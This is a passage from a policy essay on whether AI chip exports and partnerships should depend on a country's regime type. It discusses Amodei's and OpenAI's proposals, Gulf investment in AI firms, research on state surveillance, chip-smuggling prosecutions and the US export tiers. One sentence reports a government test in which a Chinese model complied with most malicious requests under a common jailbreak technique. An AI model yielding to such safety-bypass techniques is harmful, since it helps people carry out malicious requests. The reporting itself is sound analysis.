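The fifth premise is therefore too strong, and the third and fourth hold only for some countries. The argument is stronger if an autocratic government is treated as a reason for suspicion, which other evidence can outweigh. Amodei and OpenAI both recommend something closer to this than to a strict rule.

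### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition that would start with democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met its standards, which include a refusal to use AI for repression. Members would also need safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States, such as autonomous weapons that respond to court orders and legislation. An absolute monarchy could in principle join, but it would struggle to provide these safeguards.

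OpenAI (2025) applies the word "democratic" to the technology, defining democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect long-standing democratic principles. Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to "amass control". OpenAI published this definition alongside OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres, a customised ChatGPT and a national start-up fund. Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (Axios, *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025).

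A monarchy could buy democratic AI in this sense, at least if it promised not to use the system for political control. OpenAI's security statement for the programme uses the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI", which comes close to treating American origin as what makes AI democratic.

Lehane's tiers are similar. China and a small group of aligned countries would get nothing, but Lehane did not require countries to hold elections to get the best terms.

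OpenAI is more demanding about armies and police forces. Its principles for national security partnerships concede that some important American allies and partners may not fit a "democracy-based framework". OpenAI says strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not decide the matter alone, and that it will also consider democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. It does not say how much weight regime type carries among these considerations.

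### Gulf money in American AI companies

Anthropic once turned down Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. In 2025, Amodei told employees in an internal memo that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the memo, and The Decoder summarised it. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that capital. He acknowledged that the deal would enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it.

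The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that Amodei expected an authoritarian investor to gain some soft power over Anthropic. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he dismissed as a "Comms Headache".

The UAE money came in 2026 through MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi's royal family controls. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the emirate's national security chief and the chairman of G42. MGX joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February and its $65 billion round in May, which valued the company at $965 billion. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also invested in the May round (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). MGX did well when Anthropic's shares began trading in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*).

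OpenAI has similar ties. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, and Neowin's *OpenAI unveils global initiative to support democratic AI development* lists MGX among Stargate's partners. Governments that join OpenAI for Countries must also invest in expanding Stargate, so their money helps pay for the American lead.

None of this refutes the argument for democratic leadership. A minority shareholder does not normally receive model weights or decide who gets chips, and The Intercept accepts that the Emirati stake is probably small and its influence limited. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up access to Anthropic's tools for their staff, but many companies use Claude, so this is weak evidence of anything sinister.

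Amodei's reasoning in the memo is a bigger problem for a strict rule than the money is. He weighed a known harm, richer dictators, against the benefit of keeping Anthropic at the frontier, and decided the benefit was larger. An official who licenses chips for the UAE can weigh Emirati repression against a stronger position relative to China in the same way. Amodei could reply that chips confer power directly and shares do not. That is a fair distinction, but it depends on what the autocracy receives, which the regime label does not show.

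### The case for selling to partners anyway

Opponents of a democracy test argue that a rejected government would still want data centres and AI models, and that Chinese companies would gladly supply them. Lehane expects China to use its Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure finance to push Chinese AI on countries that need funds. He wants the United States to concentrate on "winning diffusion", which means getting as much of the world as possible to build on American systems.

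Anthropic agrees with part of this, despite its warnings about autocracy. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through poorer countries, running older chips and models that are cheap and good enough. China can spare the chips because its own companies use American ones bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic therefore urges Washington to promote exports of American AI as well as tighten controls on China. The Trump administration had already adopted the policy of promoting exports in July 2025, when the president signed an order on promoting what officials call the American AI technology stack, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

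The competition is over models as well as chips. According to Just Security, CSET and two other Washington research groups warn that China could embed "authoritarian values" in models that developing countries adopt, unless there are compelling American alternatives. OpenAI has released free models, which its *Open weights and AI for all* presents partly as a way to keep allies and partners on "US-led rails". Chinese models may also be less safe. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safety training, compared with 8% for American models.

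The strength of the argument depends on what China can supply. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's compute output, already small relative to Nvidia's, will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Huawei could hardly replace the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips a year that the UAE has sought. It could equip a modest government data centre, and any country can download a Chinese open-weight model. The threat to turn to China is therefore most credible from countries that need little compute and least credible from the Gulf monarchies, at least while Chinese chips remain scarce. Gulf investors could still fund Chinese chipmakers, which would make the threat more credible over time.

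Selling also gives a supplier influence, because one that refuses a sale can't impose conditions on the buyer. Lehane would require data centres to exclude Chinese equipment, keep out the military and intelligence services of hostile states, and remain under the control of firms from favoured countries. He also wants closer economic ties with less trusted buyers, presumably because a government with more to lose will be more careful. But an American company that relies on a Gulf government for capital or electricity may become reluctant to criticise it, as Amodei concedes in his remark about soft power.

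The most ambitious claim is that engagement can liberalise a partner. Lehane would give less trusted countries a transparent path to better terms if they adopted democratic AI principles and controlled diversion. Amodei's coalition relies on the same incentive, since it would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion more harmful. Access to a good AI model might also help citizens directly, by giving them information their government wants to withhold.

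There is very little evidence that selling chips to an absolute monarchy will liberalise it. Levitsky and Way's 2010 book found that competitive authoritarian regimes with dense ties to the West were more likely to democratise after the Cold War, but those regimes already had real elections that an opposition could win, and the Gulf monarchies do not. Hungary became less democratic under Orbán despite having about as many Western ties as a country can have. A condition with a measurable target, such as the release of named prisoners or an end to a surveillance programme, would be more credible than relying on contact alone.

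### The human-rights objection to both cases

Both cases are largely about which states will hold power and can leave out the people who live under the buyer's government. The Intercept reports that the UAE has no political parties, free press or open elections, and that speech that damages "national unity" can bring life imprisonment or death. The State Department's own report for 2024 records credible accounts of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the pursuit of critics abroad.

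Some of this repression already involves AI. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through ToTok, a messaging app that a researcher at the University of Toronto later linked to G42. An engineer who worked at G42 at the time told WIRED that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat for activity the government considered suspicious. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who supports chip controls on China, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, uses AI extensively for surveillance.

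Advocates of engagement have a timing problem, because a security service could use a new system as soon as it was running, while any liberalisation would come later, if at all. They can point out that the UAE carried out the ToTok operation without today's frontier models, so refusing to sell them would not end such surveillance. But better models would make it cheaper and more thorough, and a supplier would share responsibility for that.

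A democracy test avoids that complicity, but it would deny useful medical or educational tools to people who never chose their rulers. It would also let an elected government buy the same systems for a crackdown on a minority or for use against foreigners. Rules about particular uses would address both problems more directly. OpenAI, for example, says it will not support mass domestic surveillance by any government partner, regardless of that government's standing as an ally.

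Someone still has to find out whether a government is breaking such a rule. OpenAI admits that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings, and it relies on courts, auditors and lawmakers for much of the oversight. A citizen of Hungary or India who suspects illegal surveillance can at least sue or talk to an opposition newspaper. An Emirati who complains risks prison, and the supplier may never hear of the surveillance.

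## What regime type predicts about misuse, diversion and broken promises

A supplier that allocates chips by regime label assumes that autocracies are more likely than democracies to use AI for repression, to let chips or computing time reach China, and to break the conditions of a sale. Researchers have mostly studied these behaviours separately. The label predicts repression moderately well and diversion badly. Studies disagree on whether it predicts broken promises, and nearly all of them concern wars and treaties rather than technology.

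### How Chinese police use facial recognition

The most careful evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. Police bought more facial-recognition software, and more of the high-resolution cameras that supply it with images, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

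Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for software. To rule this out, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. They got similar results when they counted only the unrest that the weather could explain.

They used the weather again to test whether the software reduces unrest. Weather that would normally bring out protesters produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference, so the effect probably comes from policing rather than local wealth.

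Police agencies that bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This is a small, early version of what Amodei fears, a state that needs fewer people to control everyone else. The contracts also helped the industry. Within two years of its first police contract in a restive area, a firm was producing about 49% more software, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting.

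Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The bigger limitation for a chip supplier is that their study covers only one autocracy, so it cannot show that autocracy caused its findings. Police in a democracy might also buy cameras after a riot, and the cameras might work there too.

### Which governments buy surveillance AI

Comparing countries shows a less clear pattern. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. It was used in 51% of liberal democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the regimes in between. Feldstein's 2022 update found it in 97 of 179 countries.

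These counts are a poor guide to repression, because Feldstein recorded whether a country had the technology, not how the country used it. A camera network that finds stolen cars counts the same as one that identifies protesters. Rich countries also buy more technology of every kind, and most liberal democracies are rich.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, tried to separate these effects. They found 313 confirmed deals in the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, then searched company websites and news reports for more. In total, they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies.

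| Seller | 48 strong democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much, though a few heavy buyers raise their average. Beraja and colleagues then adjusted for the size of the two economies and the distance between them, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies such as robotics. Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy the other technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was about 0.5 points.

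Autocracies and weak democracies are about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI than a strong democracy of similar size (3.3 minus 3.8). They lag in advanced technology generally but have nearly caught up in this one. The paper describes them as more likely to import surveillance AI, which is true relative to their other imports. The pattern is suspicious, but it would not help an official much in guessing which countries own facial-recognition systems.

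The seller matters more. Relative to other technologies, Chinese exports of surveillance AI leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points, while American exports had no detectable lean. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for China runs from about 2 to 42 points toward these regimes, and the range for the United States runs from 17 points away from them to 14 points toward them.

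American firms might also keep quiet about embarrassing customers, although the dataset includes an American company's press release about a sale to Kuwait. When Beraja and colleagues dropped the United States and compared China with the remaining countries, the results were very similar.

The best evidence for a link with regime type is the timing of purchases. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Strong democracies did not, and neither group bought more of the other technologies in those years. Purchases by autocracies and weak democracies also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions, whereas elections got no worse in strong democracies that bought Chinese systems. Regime type is therefore a poor predictor of whether a government will buy the technology, but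 a better predictor of why it buys and what happens next.

This finding is hard to apply to Hungary or India. The study sorts countries by Polity, an older index that runs from −10 to +10, and counts a score of 7 or more as a strong democracy. In 2018 Hungary scored 10 and India 9. Both countries, whose labels are in dispute, were therefore counted as strong democracies for much of the period, so the comparison cannot show whether competitive authoritarian governments behave more like strong democracies or the other group.

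### Spyware, and what courts add

Spyware, which secretly takes over a person's phone, is a better test of intent than street cameras because it has fewer innocent uses. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Feldstein and Brian Kot found that since 2011 at least 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones. By V-Dem's classification, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies.

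V-Dem classes roughly 90 countries as autocracies and roughly 90 as democracies, so about half of the autocracies and about a third of the democracies were known buyers. An official who knew nothing about a country would put the chance that it was a known buyer at 41%, and learning that it was an autocracy would raise this only to about 48%. Of the 74 governments that bought, 56 used firms based in or connected to Israel, which is a democracy.

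Democracies differ from autocracies more in what happens after misuse. In Poland, voters removed the governing party in 2023, and the next year the new prosecutor general told parliament that the state had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against 578 people. Spain dismissed its intelligence chief in 2022 after a similar scandal. Neither country's institutions prevented the surveillance, but they exposed it and imposed consequences. A list of spyware buyers doesn't show this difference. It probably also undercounts closed autocracies, where victims have fewer journalists to tell and no independent court to ask for documents.

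Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones's *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (2014) bears on which part of democracy restrains governments. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a factor had a statistically significant association with abuses. Hill and Jones tested whether knowing the factor improved predictions for cases not used to fit the model, which is closer to what a licensing official needs. Few factors helped much, but features of the legal system, such as independent courts and constitutional guarantees of a fair trial, did impressively well.

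Democracy scores predicted some kinds of repression, such as political imprisonment, much better than others. Hill and Jones attribute this to the fact that measures of democracy partly count the same abuses. V-Dem's electoral index has the same problem, since it includes freedom of expression and association. Jailing critics lowers a government's score, so using the score to predict political imprisonment is partly circular.

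The overlap may not matter to an official who only wants a forecast, but it weakens the claim that elections themselves restrain a government. It also suggests the shortcut of looking directly at how the government treats critics and whether courts ever rule against it. For a closed autocracy, this will usually give the same answer as the regime label. The answers are most likely to differ for mixed regimes, where courts may be stronger or weaker than the elections.

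All of this evidence predates the wide use of frontier AI. Police and intelligence agencies buy facial recognition and spyware for specific purposes, and researchers can sometimes find the contracts. A general-purpose data centre can serve both hospitals and a security service without a second contract, so future studies of this kind will be harder.

### Megaspeed

Diversion is different, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, shows. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), it became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023. American authorities began investigating it the following year on suspicion of helping Chinese customers get around the export controls. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises, and Nvidia stopped selling to it.

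In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A listed firm needs a licence for American goods and is unlikely to get one. The department also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other firms around $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, with assets worth roughly $2.2 billion, had pledged its whole business to Apex. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that prepayments of this kind are common in the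 industry.

Nobody has yet established that Megaspeed broke the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the listing. The accusation may be hard to prove, because for years a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely, the legal question may be who really owned and controlled Megaspeed.

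Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, controlled the company until late 2023, then transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore firm, which is now also on the blacklist. American authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore investigated her for possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, but not for espionage.

A supplier that refused every country V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy would have refused Singapore, and supporters of a democracy test could fairly count this as a success. But the allegations have nothing to do with how Singapore chooses its government. The city has excellent ports, banks and commercial courts, which attract legitimate companies as well as firms that want to look legitimate. Chinese firms set up offices there partly to reduce their exposure to tensions with Washington, a practice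 known as "Singapore-washing".

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore answered American criticism by calling itself a trusted hub with a strong rule of law. That description is reasonable, but a strong rule of law does not rule out diversion. Reliable courts may restrain a government from abusing its citizens, yet they also attract traders who need contracts enforced, whatever goods they ship.

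### Smuggling routes through democracies

Several of the other alleged schemes began in the United States. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. In Tampa, Florida, the supposed buyer was a property firm that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors in Houston allege that Nvidia's markings were removed from the goods at an American warehouse and replaced with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

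The largest case is the $2.5 billion Supermicro prosecution. Prosecutors say the conspirators sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummy machines. They also say a December 2025 recording shows a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large.

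In October 2026 the FBI arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026).

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan, which V-Dem classes as a liberal democracy, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China. The accused include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

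These schemes have little in common politically, but each involves a front company or a cooperative employee, a customer in China, and often a stop in a busy trading centre. Raymond Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Shang-Jin Wei found a similar pattern with ordinary goods in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008). A larger share of exports to China went through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs on the product were higher, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. Trading hubs are useful for evasion because so many goods change hands there.

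Gaps in licensing rules also make diversion easier. In one Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors say neither destination required a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. Smugglers choosing a route presumably care much more about licence requirements than about how democratic a country's elections are.

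Another gap concerned the ownership of chip buyers. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's worldwide scheme, exporters were unsure whether this older requirement still applied. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

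Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners.

American policy now follows these predictors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The five countries include both an electoral democracy, Brazil, and an electoral autocracy, Thailand.

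The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre in any country if it will provide large amounts of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed state. Data centres have to check their customers' ownership.

Sales to a buyer in the five countries do not need the new country licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. This exemption looks generous after the Supermicro case, though it may exist because an American parent company is easier to investigate and punish than a foreign one.

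### What the known cases leave out

The known cases are a biased sample. American prosecutors can most easily charge people who are in the United States or who dealt with American companies, which partly explains why so many known cases have an American link. Singapore and Taiwan have also run their own investigations. Singapore opened its Megaspeed inquiry in February 2025 and later complained that it had received only "limited" American help.

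Politics also affects the Entity List. The Commerce Department added no companies to it between October 2025 and the Megaspeed announcement. Reuters reported that officials had held back more than 100 firms flagged as security risks to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Megaspeed had been under investigation since 2024, but the department listed it only after senior officials had publicly complained about the delay, and about two weeks after news reports of personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang.

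None of these cases centres on the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which is mildly reassuring at best. Neither country has a free press that might expose diversion, and G42's past links to China gave American officials a reason to worry. A closed autocracy could have few known cases because the state tracks every chip and little is diverted, or because no independent observer is allowed to check.

Case counts also can't show whether one country is riskier than another, because no public source gives the share of each country's chips that were diverted. Singapore handles far more chips than most countries, so it would produce more cases even if its shipments were no more likely to be diverted. The few prosecutions also cover only part of the illicit trade, and Epoch AI can estimate the size of that trade only very roughly.

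With so few cases, a weak effect of regime type could easily go unnoticed. A strong effect seems unlikely, because the documented routes run through Taiwan and the United States as well as Singapore. The customer's ownership and rental contracts look like the best predictors, followed by a trading hub with loose licensing. Even these may not last, because if the November rule works, smugglers will move to countries it does not name.

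### Alliances and kept promises

The Gulf deals depend on promises to keep Chinese personnel out, allow inspections and not pass chips on. These promises are too new for anyone to have counted how often governments keep them. The closest large body of evidence is about military alliances.

By an early estimate, allies had honoured their commitments in only 27% of wars. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell corrected this figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) by reading the treaties. Many allies that stayed out of a war had never promised to join one of that kind. Judged by what the treaties required, states kept their word about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

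*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) examines which states break their alliance commitments. Democracies were less likely to do so than other states. Major powers were more likely to, presumably because reputational damage hurt them less. Violations were also more common when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed. That last result matters for mixed regimes because their classifications change more often than those of democracies or closed autocracies.

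In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied how political change affected alliances from 1919 to 1989. Governments, mainly in non-democracies, tended to abandon alliances when a new leader came to power with the support of different social groups. In democracies, alliances usually outlasted such changes.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argued that democratic majorities shift, so a promise that suited one electorate may not suit the next, and they found that democracies were less likely to help an ally at war. The two sides measure reliability differently, and Leeds's measure, whether a state did what its treaty specified, is the better comparison for a chip agreement with written conditions.

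A democracy may keep its promises because voters punish leaders who break them. Jessica Weeks pointed out in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that some autocrats also face people who can remove them. A party committee or a group of generals can punish a leader if its members can coordinate, and foreigners can rely on this if they can see that it is possible. Weeks tested the idea by comparing how often states resisted threats from different types of regime in military disputes. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, though they did over those where one person controlled everything.

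By this reasoning, a monarchy's reliability would depend on whether the ruling family can restrain its head. Senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964. It is much less certain that they could do the same to Mohammed bin Salman, who has removed many of his rivals. V-Dem's "closed autocracy" category covers both situations.

Weeks's result is about threats, not promises, so it is only indirect evidence about a chip contract. The data also have problems. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many of the disputes in the standard dataset did not involve a real threat. When they used a dataset restricted to demands backed by threats, democracies did no better than autocracies.

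Some components of democracy may matter more than the label here too. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum argued in *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places* (2014) that voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment only if they hear about it. They found that democracies' threats were more credible where several parties competed and most people had access to news media. An electoral democracy with a compliant press would lose much of this credibility.

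Courts are the best-supported predictor of compliance in the study whose subject most resembles a trade agreement. In *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), Beth Simmons examined governments' promises to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. Governments were more likely to comply if they had a strong domestic rule of law or if their neighbours complied. Simmons suggests that a country known for protecting property does not want to risk that reputation. Her reasoning could apply about as well to Singapore or the UAE, whose economies depend on foreign investors, as to many democracies.

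Other governments can usually see when a state violates an alliance treaty or a currency rule. They know, for example, whether an ally joined a war. Violations of chip agreements are easier to hide. A state that quietly lets a Chinese company use its data centre may never be caught, and its leaders won't be punished at home if nobody there finds out. A free press and independent courts make discovery more likely. A ruling family strong enough to depose its head might know about the arrangement from the start, but it would have little reason to punish him if it was sharing the profits.

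## How American chip rules sort countries

Ownership, rental contracts and working courts look like better guides to misuse than regime type, but they are harder to identify than a shipment's destination, so American chip rules start from lists of countries. BIS has redrawn these lists several times since 2023. Its stated criteria mostly concern diversion, security ties and, more recently, whether American buyers have enough chips. Regime type is not among them, although one of the lists appears to follow it.

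### Country Groups and the 2023 controls

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were aimed at China and Macau. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It used the existing Country Groups in US export rules instead of writing a new list. The 2023 rule applied to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured countries.

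BIS says it places countries in D:1 for national security concerns, in D:4 for missile proliferation, and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. It extended the chip controls to all three groups for a different reason, "to address diversion concerns". It feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China and Macau.

The old country groups were a rough fit for chip controls. Officials drew up the missile list, D:4, long before the smuggling of Nvidia servers began. It includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so buyers there now needed a licence. Buyers in Moldova, which V-Dem then classed as an electoral democracy, also needed one because the country is in D:1 with much of the former Soviet Union. Buyers in Hungary and India did not need a licence because neither country is in any of the three groups.

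The requirement was milder than it sounds, because BIS would presume approval outside D:5. It would presume denial only if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. On paper, the Dubai branch of a Chinese company could expect to be refused where an Emirati company with Emirati owners could expect approval.

The 2023 text does mention repression. Replying to a public comment about surveillance in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that it had blacklisted Xinjiang's public security bureau and 18 local bureaus under it for their part in the mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. BIS was judging the conduct of particular agencies, and it could judge a police force that answers to an elected government in the same way.

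### The three tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls these arguably the most complex export controls ever issued and sorts the countries into three tiers.

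The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could buy chips without a licence if its ultimate parent also had its headquarters in the tier. The company also had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model.

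The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. Perkins Coie lists 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Lebanon and Haiti. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier. Every other country was in the middle tier.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government must have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and the country must have an "ecosystem" that would lead its firms to use advanced AI for the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and its partners. Neither criterion mentions elections, courts or civil liberties. The second is so loose that almost any friendly country with a technology industry could meet it. BIS did not explain which criterion Poland or Switzerland had failed.

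The same 18 partners also received favourable treatment for model weights, but in the second criterion the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced shared security interests with a requirement that the ecosystem encourage uses with "significant economic benefits". Since the list stayed the same while the criterion changed, officials may have chosen the countries first.

In its account of the dangers of AI, BIS quoted an October 2024 presidential memorandum warning that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide", and cited mass surveillance as one of the human rights abuses that AI might assist. It did not use either concern as a criterion for sorting countries.

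When officials announced the list, they described the top-tier countries as close allies, which is not quite accurate either. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan promised to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and "closely allied countries". Yet the top tier included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Nineteen NATO members, including Hungary, were in the middle tier.

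### The cap on middle-tier countries

For each middle-tier country, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached a cap, then refuse them. All the chips licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027 could add up to at most 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to classify chips. Perkins Coie estimates that this equals roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.

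The cap was the same for every country, so India got the same allocation as Iceland. A uniform cap means nobody has to rank 150 governments, but it doesn't reflect what a country needs or how much risk it poses.

A government could double its cap to about 100,000 GPUs by promising to protect the chips in line with American national security interests. An absolute monarch can make such a promise as easily as a prime minister, perhaps more easily, because no parliament has to agree. BIS would have judged the promise by its effect on chip security.

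Small orders did not count towards the cap. Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 high-end GPUs a year without a licence if it bought directly and had no parent company in an arms-embargoed state. That is plenty for a university or hospital group but far too little to train a frontier model.

### Trusted companies in middle-tier countries

A company's status would often have mattered more than the cap, which got most of the attention. BIS can approve a data centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", and the operator may then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into two kinds.

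A company from the top tier could apply to become a universal validated end user, which would allow it to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. A company with that status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

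Under the 7 per cent cap, a cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million high-end GPUs could have put 70,000 of them in the UAE, more than the country's basic allocation. A second company could have done the same. The political limit on the UAE would therefore have depended on how large Microsoft and Amazon were and how much of their capacity they wanted to put there.

Companies from middle-tier countries could apply to become national validated end users. Approval gave a company a separate allowance in each country, which started at 633 million units in early 2025, or about 40,000 high-end GPUs, and was due to rise to 5.06 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 GPUs. BIS set these figures to keep each company about a year behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips bought under these allowances did not count towards the national cap, and several approved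 companies could operate in one country.

G42 could in principle have applied for approval, which would have let it acquire six times the UAE's national chip cap by 2027 without any change in how the UAE is governed. Applicants had to disclose their business and corporate ties to governments and armed forces in arms-embargoed states, and to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Both the owner and the operator of a data centre needed approval.

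These questions about who owns the chips, who runs them and who can log in are close to the ones suggested by the diversion cases. They are much less useful for guarding against domestic repression, because a company with excellent security and no Chinese shareholders can still have a contract with the secret police.

Another part of the rule did include a human rights question. Exporters could send some less powerful chips to arms-embargoed states after notifying BIS, and reviewers would consider whether the buyer had military or intelligence ties that raised "national security or human rights concerns". Here too, officials would have examined the buyer rather than its country's system of government.

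### The tiers compared with V-Dem's classes

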